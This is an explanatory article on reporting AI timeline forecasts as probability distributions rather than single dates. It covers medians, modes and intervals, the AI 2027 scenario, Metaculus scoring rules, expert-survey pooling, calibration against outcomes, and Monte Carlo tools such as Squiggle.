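# Expressing AI forecasts as probability distributions rather than point estimates

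## What a distribution says that a single number leaves out

People who plan around artificial intelligence want to know when AI systems will match the best human experts, or how much computing power the largest training run of 2028 will use. A forecaster can answer with a point estimate, which is one number, such as a year, or with a probability distribution, which states how likely each possible value is. Forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect are called AI timelines. Public argument about them relies largely on point estimates, even though several of the forecasters behind those estimates have published full distributions.

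### Reading a distribution

A distribution is usually drawn as a curve above a line of possible values, here years. The height of the curve at a value is the density, which is not itself a probability. The probability that the outcome falls between two values is the area under the curve between them, and the area under the whole curve is 100%. A tall, narrow hump and a low, wide one can therefore represent the same probability if their areas are equal.

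A cumulative distribution carries the same information as a density. For each value, it gives the probability that the outcome is at or below that value. If the forecast is for a date, this is the chance that the event has happened by then. The curve starts near zero and climbs fastest where the density is high. Reading the curve from a probability to a value gives a percentile. The 10th percentile is the value below which 10% of the probability lies, and the 50th is the median, which the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. An 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, leaving a 20% chance that the outcome falls outside it.

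Two other common summaries are the mode, which is the most likely value, where the curve peaks, and the mean, which is the average of all possible values weighted by their probabilities. In a symmetrical hump the mode, median and mean are equal, but AI timelines are rarely symmetrical. A future event cannot happen before today and might take a century, so the curve rises steeply on the left and falls slowly on the right. Suppose a forecaster gives equal probability to five dates: 2028, 2029, 2030, 2035 and 2080. The median is 2030, but the one late date raises the mean to about 2040. Changing 2080 to 2180 raises the mean to about 2060 and leaves the median at 2030. If the forecaster gives any probability to "never", the mean is not finite, which is a good reason to report medians for dates.

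A single probability fully describes a forecast for a yes-or-no question, but not for a question about a quantity. If the question is "Will such a system exist before 2028?", a forecaster who answers "30%" must give the other 70% to "no". If the question is "When will such a system exist?", "30% before 2028" fixes only one point on the cumulative distribution, and very different curves can pass through that point.

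### One forecast, read closely

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, publishes his timelines as full probability distributions. The philosopher Toby Ord used one from early 2026 as the leading example in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. It shows Kokotajlo's probabilities for when an AI system will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, its median is 2030, and its 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divided it by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Adding these figures in date order gives a rough cumulative distribution.

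| Date | Chance that the system has arrived by then |
|---|---|
| During 2027 | 10% |
| 2028, at the peak | 27% |
| January 2029, end of the current term | 28% |
| 2030 | 50% |
| January 2033, end of the next term | 63% |
| January 2037, end of the term after that | 76% |
| Some point after 2050 | 90% |

From January 2029 to January 2033, the probability rises by nearly nine percentage points a year. It rises by about three points a year over the next four years, and by one point a year or less after that.

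Someone who hears only "2028" could think Kokotajlo expected the system to exist by then, when he put the chance at 27%. The mode also depends on how finely time is divided. The most likely single year is in the current presidential term, but the most likely term is the next one. And if the top of the curve is nearly flat, the mode can jump when little else has changed. Later in 2026, a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog noticed that Kokotajlo's most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028, while his chance of arrival by the end of 2027 had fallen only from 25% to 23%.

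"2030" is a better number to give because it is at least the median, with even odds of an earlier or later date. But a forecaster who was nearly sure of 2030, give or take a few months, would report the same median, so a listener who hears only "2030" can't tell that this forecast gives a one in ten chance of a date after 2050.

"Four years" is the same median counted from early 2026. It is probably the worst of the three because almost everyone, Ord thinks, would take it to mean something like "between 3 and 5 years". On Kokotajlo's figures, the chance of arrival in that window, roughly early 2029 to early 2031, is only a little over 20%.

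Single numbers can also make forecasters look further apart than they are. Ord compares three curves from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, for the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves overlapped a good deal and had the same lopsided shape, stretched to different widths. Ord's own curve is for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. It has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. On that curve, AI could transform the world within a few years, though ten or twenty years is more likely. People who stress one of those points often think they are contradicting people who stress the other.

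Kokotajlo's forecasts have since changed. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's medians for this milestone about a year and a half earlier. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 35% to 65%, compared with somewhere between 10% and 27% on the early-2026 curve.

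### How "AI 2027" became a prediction of 2027

*AI 2027* shows how giving a single year instead of a distribution can mislead readers. This detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and reaching superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, by the end of that year. Many readers took the title as the authors' forecast of when this would happen. But when *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median for top-expert AI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

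The choice of 2027 was partly an accident of drafting. The year started as Kokotajlo's median and was published as a mode. It had been his median since late 2022 and still was when the writing began in early 2024. His median moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, but the story kept its dates. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text for a general audience, gave two reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*: 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, and "it would be annoying to change". Lifland similarly said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that moving the events by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, and that everyone on the team saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it.

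AI 2027 added to the confusion by describing its scenario in several ways. The foreword calls it a "best guess" and also "one of many possible futures", and gives the goal as "predictive accuracy". Alexander suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that things go faster than in 80% of the possibilities, which puts its date at about the 20th percentile. These descriptions are compatible, but a reader needs to have the distribution in mind to see how. In a distribution with a long right tail, the peak falls well before the median, so the most likely year can also be an early one. An illustrative scenario can fall anywhere on the distribution. A reader who sees "best guess" beside "2027" could naturally but mistakenly conclude that the forecast gave 2027 even odds.

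In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives another reason why a story of this sort tends to run early. *AI 2027* follows the most plausible next event at each step, so it contains no upsets. The real world will contain some, such as a war, a tariff on chips or a drastic new law, and upsets can delay AI by more than lucky breaks can hasten it. Lifland made a similar point on AXRP. If some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome for the month will never include one. But over two years the chance of at least one is about 52%, assuming the months are independent.

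The arithmetic of medians works in the same direction, because a scenario that gives every stage its typical length will usually finish before the overall median. Suppose a project has two independent stages, each of which takes one, two or nine years with equal probability. Each stage has a median of two years, but five of the nine equally likely combinations last ten years or more, so the median for the whole project is ten years rather than four. (Means do add up, and here four years plus four makes eight.) Lifland's own forecasts show the same effect. He put the median for automating coding at about 2032 and the median for top-expert AI at about 2035, three years apart, but his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years.

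Other forecasts also had a gap between peak and median. MIRI noted that, at the time, the curves for artificial general intelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold peaked in 2027 or at the very end of that year, with medians in 2031.

When the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model, newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their date. The group objected that articles in *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and elsewhere had compared the old mode, or most likely year, with the new model's output when every input was set to its median. Several had also attributed Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* called 2027 a "central estimate" and also said the authors had expected events that would "likely occur by 2027", which would have required a median no later than that year. Kokotajlo's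 median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. The most likely year had hardly changed for either of them, and Lifland put it around 2028 or 2029.

The reporters had some excuse, because the AI Futures Project, by its own admission, had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Lifland says the title drew more attention to the exact year than the team had anticipated. The authors did not add a note to the foreword until November 2025, more than seven months after publication, saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

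### Formats, and what each one loses

Many public forecasts give a date or two and express the probabilities in words. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected AI equivalent to a country of geniuses "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". This gives two points on a cumulative distribution without their probabilities, so people have to supply their own figures for "possibly" and "almost certainly".

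An 80% interval gives the ends of a range but omits the median. Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve gave a 76% chance of arrival by January 2037, but a reader who saw only "2027 to after 2050" might guess that the even-odds date was around 2039, the middle of the range. Adding the median prevents this mistake, and three percentiles are enough to show that a curve is lopsided. Lifland forecast the date of automated coding, the point at which a leading AI company would rather do without its human software engineers than without AI. He gave a 20th percentile of about the end of 2027, a median of about 2032 and a 75th percentile in the late 2030s, perhaps 2040. The gap above the median is longer than the gap below it, even though it contains less probability (25% compared with 30%). Three percentiles still don't show where the curve peaks or how far the tail extends beyond the last of them.

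Other forecasters choose dates and give the probability that the event will happen by each one. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead gave automated coding a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. This format suits a reader with a deadline, and it allows for the event never happening, since the probabilities need not reach 100%. But these figures don't show where before January 2030 the median falls, and the last 20% could fall in 2036 or in the next century. Probabilities for separate periods, such as Ord's presidential terms, are easy to grasp but don't show how the probability is spread within each period.

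A full curve loses the least information, but the choice of curve matters. On a density plot, readers look first at the peak, which can make a 27% chance look like a prediction, and few people can judge areas in a long tail that may run off the edge of the chart. A cumulative plot makes the peak hard to find but lets readers take percentiles directly off the axis. Ord reads Epoch AI's 2023 plot of leading timelines this way, finding where each line crosses 10% and 90%, and the interval between them is at least 50 years wide for every line. Curves are also hard to convey in speech, and a smooth one can look more exact than the thinking behind it, since a forecaster may have firm views about only a few of its points.

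None of these formats shows what the forecast assumes. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* clarified that the dates describe progress as fast as is technically feasible, so they are a poor guide to when things will actually happen if someone does slow AI down.

The norm for reporting is to state the spread as well as the centre, and to say which measure of centre is used. One sentence can do this for Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast: the median is 2030, with a one-in-ten chance of arrival by some point in 2027 and a one-in-ten chance of arrival well after 2050. Ord imagines a policy-maker summarising this as "it could be next year or six presidential terms from now", with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside that range. He thinks this summary understates the information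 in the curve but is still much better than "4 years".

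## Collecting, combining and scoring people's distributions

Few forecasters have a full probability distribution in mind before someone asks for one, and the distribution they give depends on how they are asked. The combined forecast also depends on the method used to combine their answers. After the event, a score can show how good the forecast was, provided the scoring rule rewards people for reporting what they believe.

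### Drawing a curve on Metaculus

Each Metaculus question about a quantity or a date has a range, such as 0 to 100, and forecasters draw a density over it using one slider that moves the peak and others that change the shape. Each hump is a logistic distribution, which looks like a normal bell curve with slightly fatter tails. Forecasters can combine up to five humps and choose the weight of each, so someone who expects an AI system either next spring or not for several years can draw two humps instead of one wide one. A table below the graph lists the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, and a toggle switches the graph to the cumulative distribution.

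The ends of a question's range can be closed or open. A candidate's vote share can't fall outside 0 to 100%, so a question with that range has closed ends. If the range is 30 to 70%, the ends have to be open so that forecasters can put some probability on "below 30%" and "above 70%". On a date question, an open upper end covers both "later" and "never". Forecasters state how much probability lies beyond that end but not how that probability is spread, so the long right tail of an AI timeline can be reduced to a single number.

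### From a curve to a score

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The most obvious rule, which gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they put on what happened, is not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with a die, where the chance of rolling a six is about 17%. Under this rule, a forecaster who reports 17% averages 0.72 points, but one who exaggerates and reports 5% averages 0.80. Using the natural logarithm of the probability as the score makes the rule proper. With the same die, reporting 17% averages −0.45, which is better than the −0.54 for reporting 5%.

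On a continuous scale, any exact value has a probability of zero, so Metaculus takes the logarithm of the density at the outcome instead. If the range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a flat curve has a height of 1 everywhere. For a question with closed ends, the Baseline score, which compares a forecast with that flat curve, is then:

Baseline score = 100 × ln(density at the outcome) ÷ 2

A flat curve scores zero. Metaculus adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every curve, which makes the worst possible score 100 × ln(0.01) ÷ 2, or −230. It also caps the density at about 35, which limits the best score to roughly +180 (the FAQ lists +183). The curve doesn't specify a density beyond an open end of the range, so if the outcome falls there, Metaculus scores the total probability the forecaster put beyond that end, as it would for a yes-or-no question.

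Suppose a question asks what percentage an AI system will score on a test, with a range of 0 to 100. Two forecasters submit bell curves centred on 50, so their forecasts would tie if scored as point estimates. One curve has a standard deviation of 5 and the other 20. (About two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre.) If the outcome is 52, the narrow curve has a density of about 7.4 there and scores about +100, while the wide one has a density of just under 2 and scores about +34. If the outcome is 80, the narrow curve's density is barely above the floor of 0.01, so it scores about −230, while the wide one scores about −21.

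Both forecasters expect a higher score from reporting the curve they believe. Someone who believes the wide curve expects about +10 from reporting it and about −77 from reporting the narrow one. Someone who believes the narrow curve expects about +79 from reporting it and +33 from hedging with the wide one.

Metaculus averages each score over the time the question is open, so an out-of-date curve keeps lowering the forecaster's score. If a question resolves early, the remaining days count as zero. Without this rule, forecasters could game any question of the form "Will this happen before 2030?" Such a question can only resolve early as a yes, so they could start near 100% and lower their forecasts later.

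### Should a near miss earn credit?

The log score is local, meaning it depends only on the height of the curve at the outcome. The narrow forecaster gets −230 whether the outcome is 80 or 95, which many users told Metaculus they found counterintuitive. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a global score, which uses the whole curve. It treats a distribution as a set of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each possible threshold (will the outcome be below 10, below 11, and so on?), and averages their squared errors, so lower is better. For a point estimate, the CRPS equals the distance from the outcome as a fraction of the range, so it can be used to compare point estimates with distributions.

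| Forecast | Log-based score at 52 | Log-based score at 80 | CRPS at 52 | CRPS at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 50, standard deviation 5 | +100 | −230 | 0.015 | 0.27 |
| Centre 50, standard deviation 20 | +34 | −21 | 0.048 | 0.20 |
| "50" | not defined | not defined | 0.020 | 0.30 |

With an outcome of 52, the point estimate scores better than the wide curve but worse than the narrow one. With an outcome of 80, it scores worse than both. If the outcome were 95, the narrow curve's CRPS would worsen to 0.42.

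Metaculus considered replacing the local score it had always used with a global one, but users were fairly evenly split, so it kept the local score. Global scores are a little more complex, and many people find them strange for curves with two humps. If a forecaster puts half the probability at 20 and half at 80, the CRPS is 0.15 when the outcome is 20 and also when it is 50, a value the forecaster had ruled out. One of the site's researchers, commenting on Metaculus's analysis of its AI forecasts, thought that local scores have better theoretical properties but probably add noise in practice.

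### How the question changes the answer

Metaculus users see the curve they are submitting, but survey respondents usually don't. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of them gave the number of years until the chance of this reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each researcher gave three points on a cumulative distribution, so the two groups should have roughly agreed.

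*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Tom Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from two groups. The median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years in the first group, and 10%, 30% and 50% in the second. The even-odds date was therefore 20 years away for the first group and 40 years away for the second.

Changing the description of the milestone made an even bigger difference. The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which ought to be close to the date for every task. The published median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. (The questions were not perfectly matched; for instance, only the one about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.) Adamczewski looked at 20 later papers that cited the survey. Seven reported a date for either milestone, and six of those gave only the date for tasks.

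Each respondent saw only the "years" form or only the "probabilities" form, so the uncertainty they expressed doesn't include the 20-year gap between the two. A survey that used only one form would not have revealed the gap.

### Fitting and pooling

The two groups gave different points on the curve, so combining their answers requires a full curve for each person. AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve set by two numbers, to each of 1,714 responses and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve gives a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

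A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two answers exactly but usually not three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Even when a curve matches all three answers, the analyst has to assume its shape between and beyond them. When Adamczewski refitted the data with more flexible curves that matched every answer, the pooled result hardly changed. These fitting problems therefore affect individual curves most, especially in their tails.

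The choice of pooling method can greatly change the combined forecast. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some event by 2035 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%. The mean reflects how confident the third researcher is, while the median would still be 10% if that researcher had said 11%. Averaging dates instead of probabilities doesn't work, because a few enormous answers dominate the mean. When people were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines doing every task, the mean answer was 1,310 years and the median was 20.

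In every case Adamczewski plotted, pooling by median gave a more concentrated distribution than pooling by mean, because the mean keeps people's disagreement as extra width. Neither method is much use when opinion splits into two camps. For 2080 and 2100, many researchers put the chance of full automation of occupations near zero and many others near 100%, so a pooled figure in the middle would match the views of very few of them.

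A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme forecasts. It pools 1% and 10% to about 3.2%, and 0.1% and 10% to about 1.0%, while the ordinary mean is above 5% for both pairs. But a single answer of exactly 0% or 100%, which some respondents gave, can force the pooled figure to the same extreme. Adamczewski settled on the median, but had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement. Pooling tasks and occupations gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of researchers put the chance by 2048 between 1% and 60%, and Adamczewski was much surer that a summary should show this range than that it should use the median. Metaculus's Community Prediction is also a median, with more weight on recent forecasts.

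### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of AI experts about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, which included 339 experts and 60 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. For most quantities, panel members give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so each person's uncertainty can be separated from the disagreement between people.

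For one question, experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert said 18%. The middle half of experts had medians between 9% and 30%, and a typical expert's own middle 50% ran from 9% to 28%. To combine the disagreement between experts with each expert's own uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's answers and averaged the curves. The middle half of the resulting distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, wider than either of the other ranges.

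The variance of a pool like this is the average variance of the individual curves (people's own uncertainty) plus the variance of their means (disagreement). Across all the questions that allowed the calculation, uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement for 51%. For members of the public, uncertainty accounted for only 37%. A chart that shows only the spread of experts' medians, or only a single expert's curve, therefore leaves out about half the variation.

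A pooled curve is safer to use as a description of expert opinion than as the best available forecast. Its tails depend on the fitted curves, and an average of well-calibrated forecasts is not itself well calibrated.

The panel's original report said that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert could be certain that 23% would choose it and still think there was almost no chance that a majority would. The Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording after readers criticized it, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

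In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that they would agree before 2100. If they do, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

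The experts' median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they gave an 80% chance. Multiplying by that 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving falls between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a median year of 2047.

### How the forecasts have held up

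Half of all outcomes should fall above a forecaster's median, so one that does is not in itself a bad sign. A forecaster's ranges are too narrow if outcomes fall outside them more often than the forecaster said they would, and the forecasts are biased if the misses keep falling on the same side.

In 2023, Metaculus reviewed its 88 resolved AI questions about quantities and dates. The Community Prediction had an average CRPS of 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a flat curve (lower is better), but its worst forecasts were overconfident. A second pooled forecast from Metaculus gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result towards extremes. It did better than the Community Prediction on yes-or-no questions but slightly worse on quantities and dates, where the added confidence made the overconfident forecasts worse.

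In more recent tests, AI has mostly progressed faster than people expected. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts of 421 people with the results at the end of 2025. The medians were almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% achieved), and too high for SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software (88% against 80.9%). They were much too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%), and for the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies ($16 billion against $30.4 billion). Most of the forecasters had short timelines, but those who expected machines to do every task by 2030 did no better than the rest.

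The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts were further off on coding. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, a model from OpenAI scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which the four best earlier models had each solved one and the new model five. The result was still within the panel's spread of opinion for 2030, since a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by then.

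The panel's FrontierMath question covered Tiers 1 to 3 but not the harder Tier 4. The median expert expected a best score of 75% by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts had a median of 90% or more. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd doesn't name the tiers, but his figure of 40% for the end of 2025 matches Epoch AI's. About three-quarters of the experts had therefore put at least even odds on the best score at the end of 2030 being lower than the one AI had reached more than four years earlier.

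The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon look better so far. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In spring 2026, the best time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, which was below both medians but already included most of the growth that the experts expected by December.

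*Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes a similar experience with a forecast of the time horizon at 50% success. By early March, the January forecast already looked "clearly too conservative", but this applied only to its median of 24 hours. The 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, so the full range still allowed for much faster progress.

Todd, a panel member, compared outcomes with forecast ranges as well as medians. Of five personal forecasts, three were inside the stated interval or on course to be, covering time horizons, AI-assisted work and company revenue. The other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low. If these intervals were the middle 50% that the panel usually asks for, three out of five is about what good calibration would produce. But five forecasts are too few to establish calibration, and two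 of the three successes depend on figures for the end of 2026. The direction of the misses is more informative, because most other people's misses were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd also estimated that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts, even though its authors' own medians were later.

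The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The panel's median expert later gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one of those problems, or substantially help to, by 2030, and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Progress was again faster than forecasters expected, but a single event that was given a 20% chance doesn't show that the panel was miscalibrated.

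Todd's explanation for the early misses also supports drawing the whole curve. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two. A median there can be a value that neither trend predicts, whereas a curve with two humps would have shown both possibilities.

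## Calculating a distribution from uncertain inputs

Someone who draws a curve directly has to weigh how hard the problem is, how fast the field is moving and what might get in the way, all at once. A forecaster can instead break the quantity into parts, put a range on each part and calculate the result. Other people can then check the reasoning for each part separately, but they also have to check the formula that combines the parts, which can be wrong even when every range is sensible.

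### A three-line model

In this invented example, AI will reach some target once developers train it with enough computing power, or compute. A forecaster thinks the gap between today's largest training runs and the required amount is 2 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that compute grows by 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. Squiggle, a small language for calculating with distributions, needs three lines for this:

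```
gap = 2 to 6
growth = 0.4 to 0.8
years = gap / growth
```

Here "2 to 6" means a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the value is below 2 and a 5% chance that it is above 6. Because both ends are positive, Squiggle uses a lognormal distribution. This is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so its values are always above zero and its longer tail is on the right.

The usual way to do the division is Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a gap and a growth rate at random from their distributions, divides the gap by the growth rate and records the answer. One draw might be a gap of 3.1 and a growth rate of 0.62, which gives 5 years, and the next 5.2 and 0.45, which gives 11.6. After 10,000 draws, the computer sorts the answers from smallest to largest. The 500th is the 5th percentile and the 5,000th is the median.

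The median here is 6.1 years and the mean is 6.6. The 90% interval runs from 3.2 to 11.7 years, and there is a 30% chance that the target is less than 5 years away. Dividing the midpoints of the two ranges, 4 by 0.6, gives 6.7 years, which is a reasonable point estimate but doesn't show that 30% chance.

Dividing the extremes gives 2.5 to 15 years, which is too wide for a 90% interval because it contains about 98% of the draws. To get 15 years, the gap has to be at the top of its range while growth is at the bottom, and two unrelated inputs rarely do this together.

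But the inputs may well be related. If AI disappoints investors, the target may be further away than expected, and spending on compute may slow. With a correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of the two inputs, large gaps tend to come with slow growth, and the interval widens to about 2.8 to 13.4 years, while the median stays the same. Ignoring correlation is equivalent to setting it to zero, which often makes the interval too narrow.

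More draws reduce random noise but don't correct mistakes in the ranges or the formula. With 1,000 draws, the 30% could easily come out as 28% or 32%, and a million draws would remove that noise.

### Guesstimate and Squiggle

Ozzie Gooen built Guesstimate, a spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges as well as numbers. A cell with a formula calculates its samples from those of the cells it refers to, so uncertainty carries through to the final result without any programming. Guesstimate suits small models, but its users can't write functions, which Gooen later called "a gigantic limitation". For example, if someone models the risk of their own cycling, anyone else who wants to use the model has to change it by hand.

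Squiggle was Gooen's attempt to fix this. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a non-profit Gooen ran, opened it to the public in 2022. Squiggle models are plain text, so people can reuse parts of them, compare versions and see exactly where two forecasters disagree. Nuño Sempere, then a researcher at QURI, wrote example estimates in Squiggle and later wrote a small library in C, a much faster language, for the same kind of calculation.

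Squiggle calculates forwards, from inputs to a result. It does not do Bayesian inference, which uses an observed result to update how likely different inputs are. In the three-line model, a forecaster who learns that compute grew by 0.9 orders of magnitude last year has to choose a new growth range and type it in. Languages such as Stan and PyMC can calculate the update from data, but they are harder to learn and slower to start. QURI intended Squiggle for writing down beliefs, and advised people to check critical numbers in other software.

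Neither tool is under much development now. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen announced a move to AI safety work at Google DeepMind, citing tight compute budgets and short AI timelines among the reasons. Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub, the site for sharing Squiggle models, will still run, with security updates and reviews of outside contributions.

### Functions as forecasts

In a 2020 talk, Gooen argued that forecasters should go beyond distributions and submit functions that return them. The three-line model becomes a function if growth is left for the reader to fill in:

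```
years(growth) = (2 to 6) / growth
```

A reader who expects growth of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year gets a median of 8.7 years, and one who expects 0.8 gets 4.3 years, so one submission covers every growth rate. In the talk, Gooen gave the example of US GDP in the coming decades, where one function could replace a separate forecast for each year.

Gooen later developed this into a plan for forecasting tournaments. Entrants would submit code, and the site would run it and score its output with an ordinary scoring rule. Code can help even with yes-or-no forecasts. For example, someone who thinks an event is 90% likely in January, and only 10% likely by December if it still hasn't happened, could submit code for that decline once instead of returning every week to lower the number.

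Advances in language models have since made Gooen much less keen on the idea. Gooen now thinks people will probably just ask a language model for a forecast when they need one, which would make the language model as a whole the thing worth scoring. A written function still has the advantage that readers can inspect its assumptions. The two can also work together, as in QURI's Squiggle AI, which used language models to write Squiggle code. It usually produced 100 to 200 lines in under three minutes for 10 to 35 cents, although its ranges tended to be too narrow.

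### From compute to dates

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated when AI would match humans by comparing the computing power of machines with that of the brain. He arrived at 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report replaced the single date with a distribution. Cotra estimated in several ways how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The estimates ranged from the computation a brain does while growing up to the computation done over all of evolution. Cotra weighted them and combined them into one distribution over the compute required, then projected how much compute developers could afford each year, allowing for better algorithms. The chance of transformative AI by a given year was the probability that developers could afford the required compute by then. The median was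 2050.

Later models kept this structure and added AI's own contribution to research. Tom Davidson's model originally gave 2040, but compute and algorithms improved faster than he had assumed. With updated inputs, it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE model gives 2034 when every input is at its median. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds. This is a conditional calculation, not a new median, but the date is far out in the early tail of the 2020 report's distribution.

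Most recent models start from what AI systems can do. Peter Wildeford's *METR Timelines Model* uses squigglepy, a Python library for Squiggle-style ranges. The model starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, and puts distributions on the present horizon, the horizon required for artificial general intelligence and the pace of growth. It has the same structure as the three-line model but uses doublings instead of orders of magnitude. Wildeford lets the doublings get easier or harder over time, but leaves out any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

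The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published in December 2025, centres on that speed-up. Each run draws a value for every uncertain input and then simulates progress over time. AI takes over some of the coding, which speeds up research. Research and extra compute make AI more capable, and it takes over more of the coding and then "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The dates on which the runs reach a milestone form the distribution.

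Some inputs are correlated. Research taste tends to improve quickly in runs where coding ability does, so runs that automate coding early also tend to progress quickly afterwards. In 17% of all runs, and 35% of those that automate coding in 2027, each doubling of the research speed-up would take less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before if research taste were the only thing improving.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he changed two inputs. He lowered his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the horizon required for automated coding from three years to one. He made the second change because of how impressive one new model seemed, which shows how much the inputs depend on judgement.

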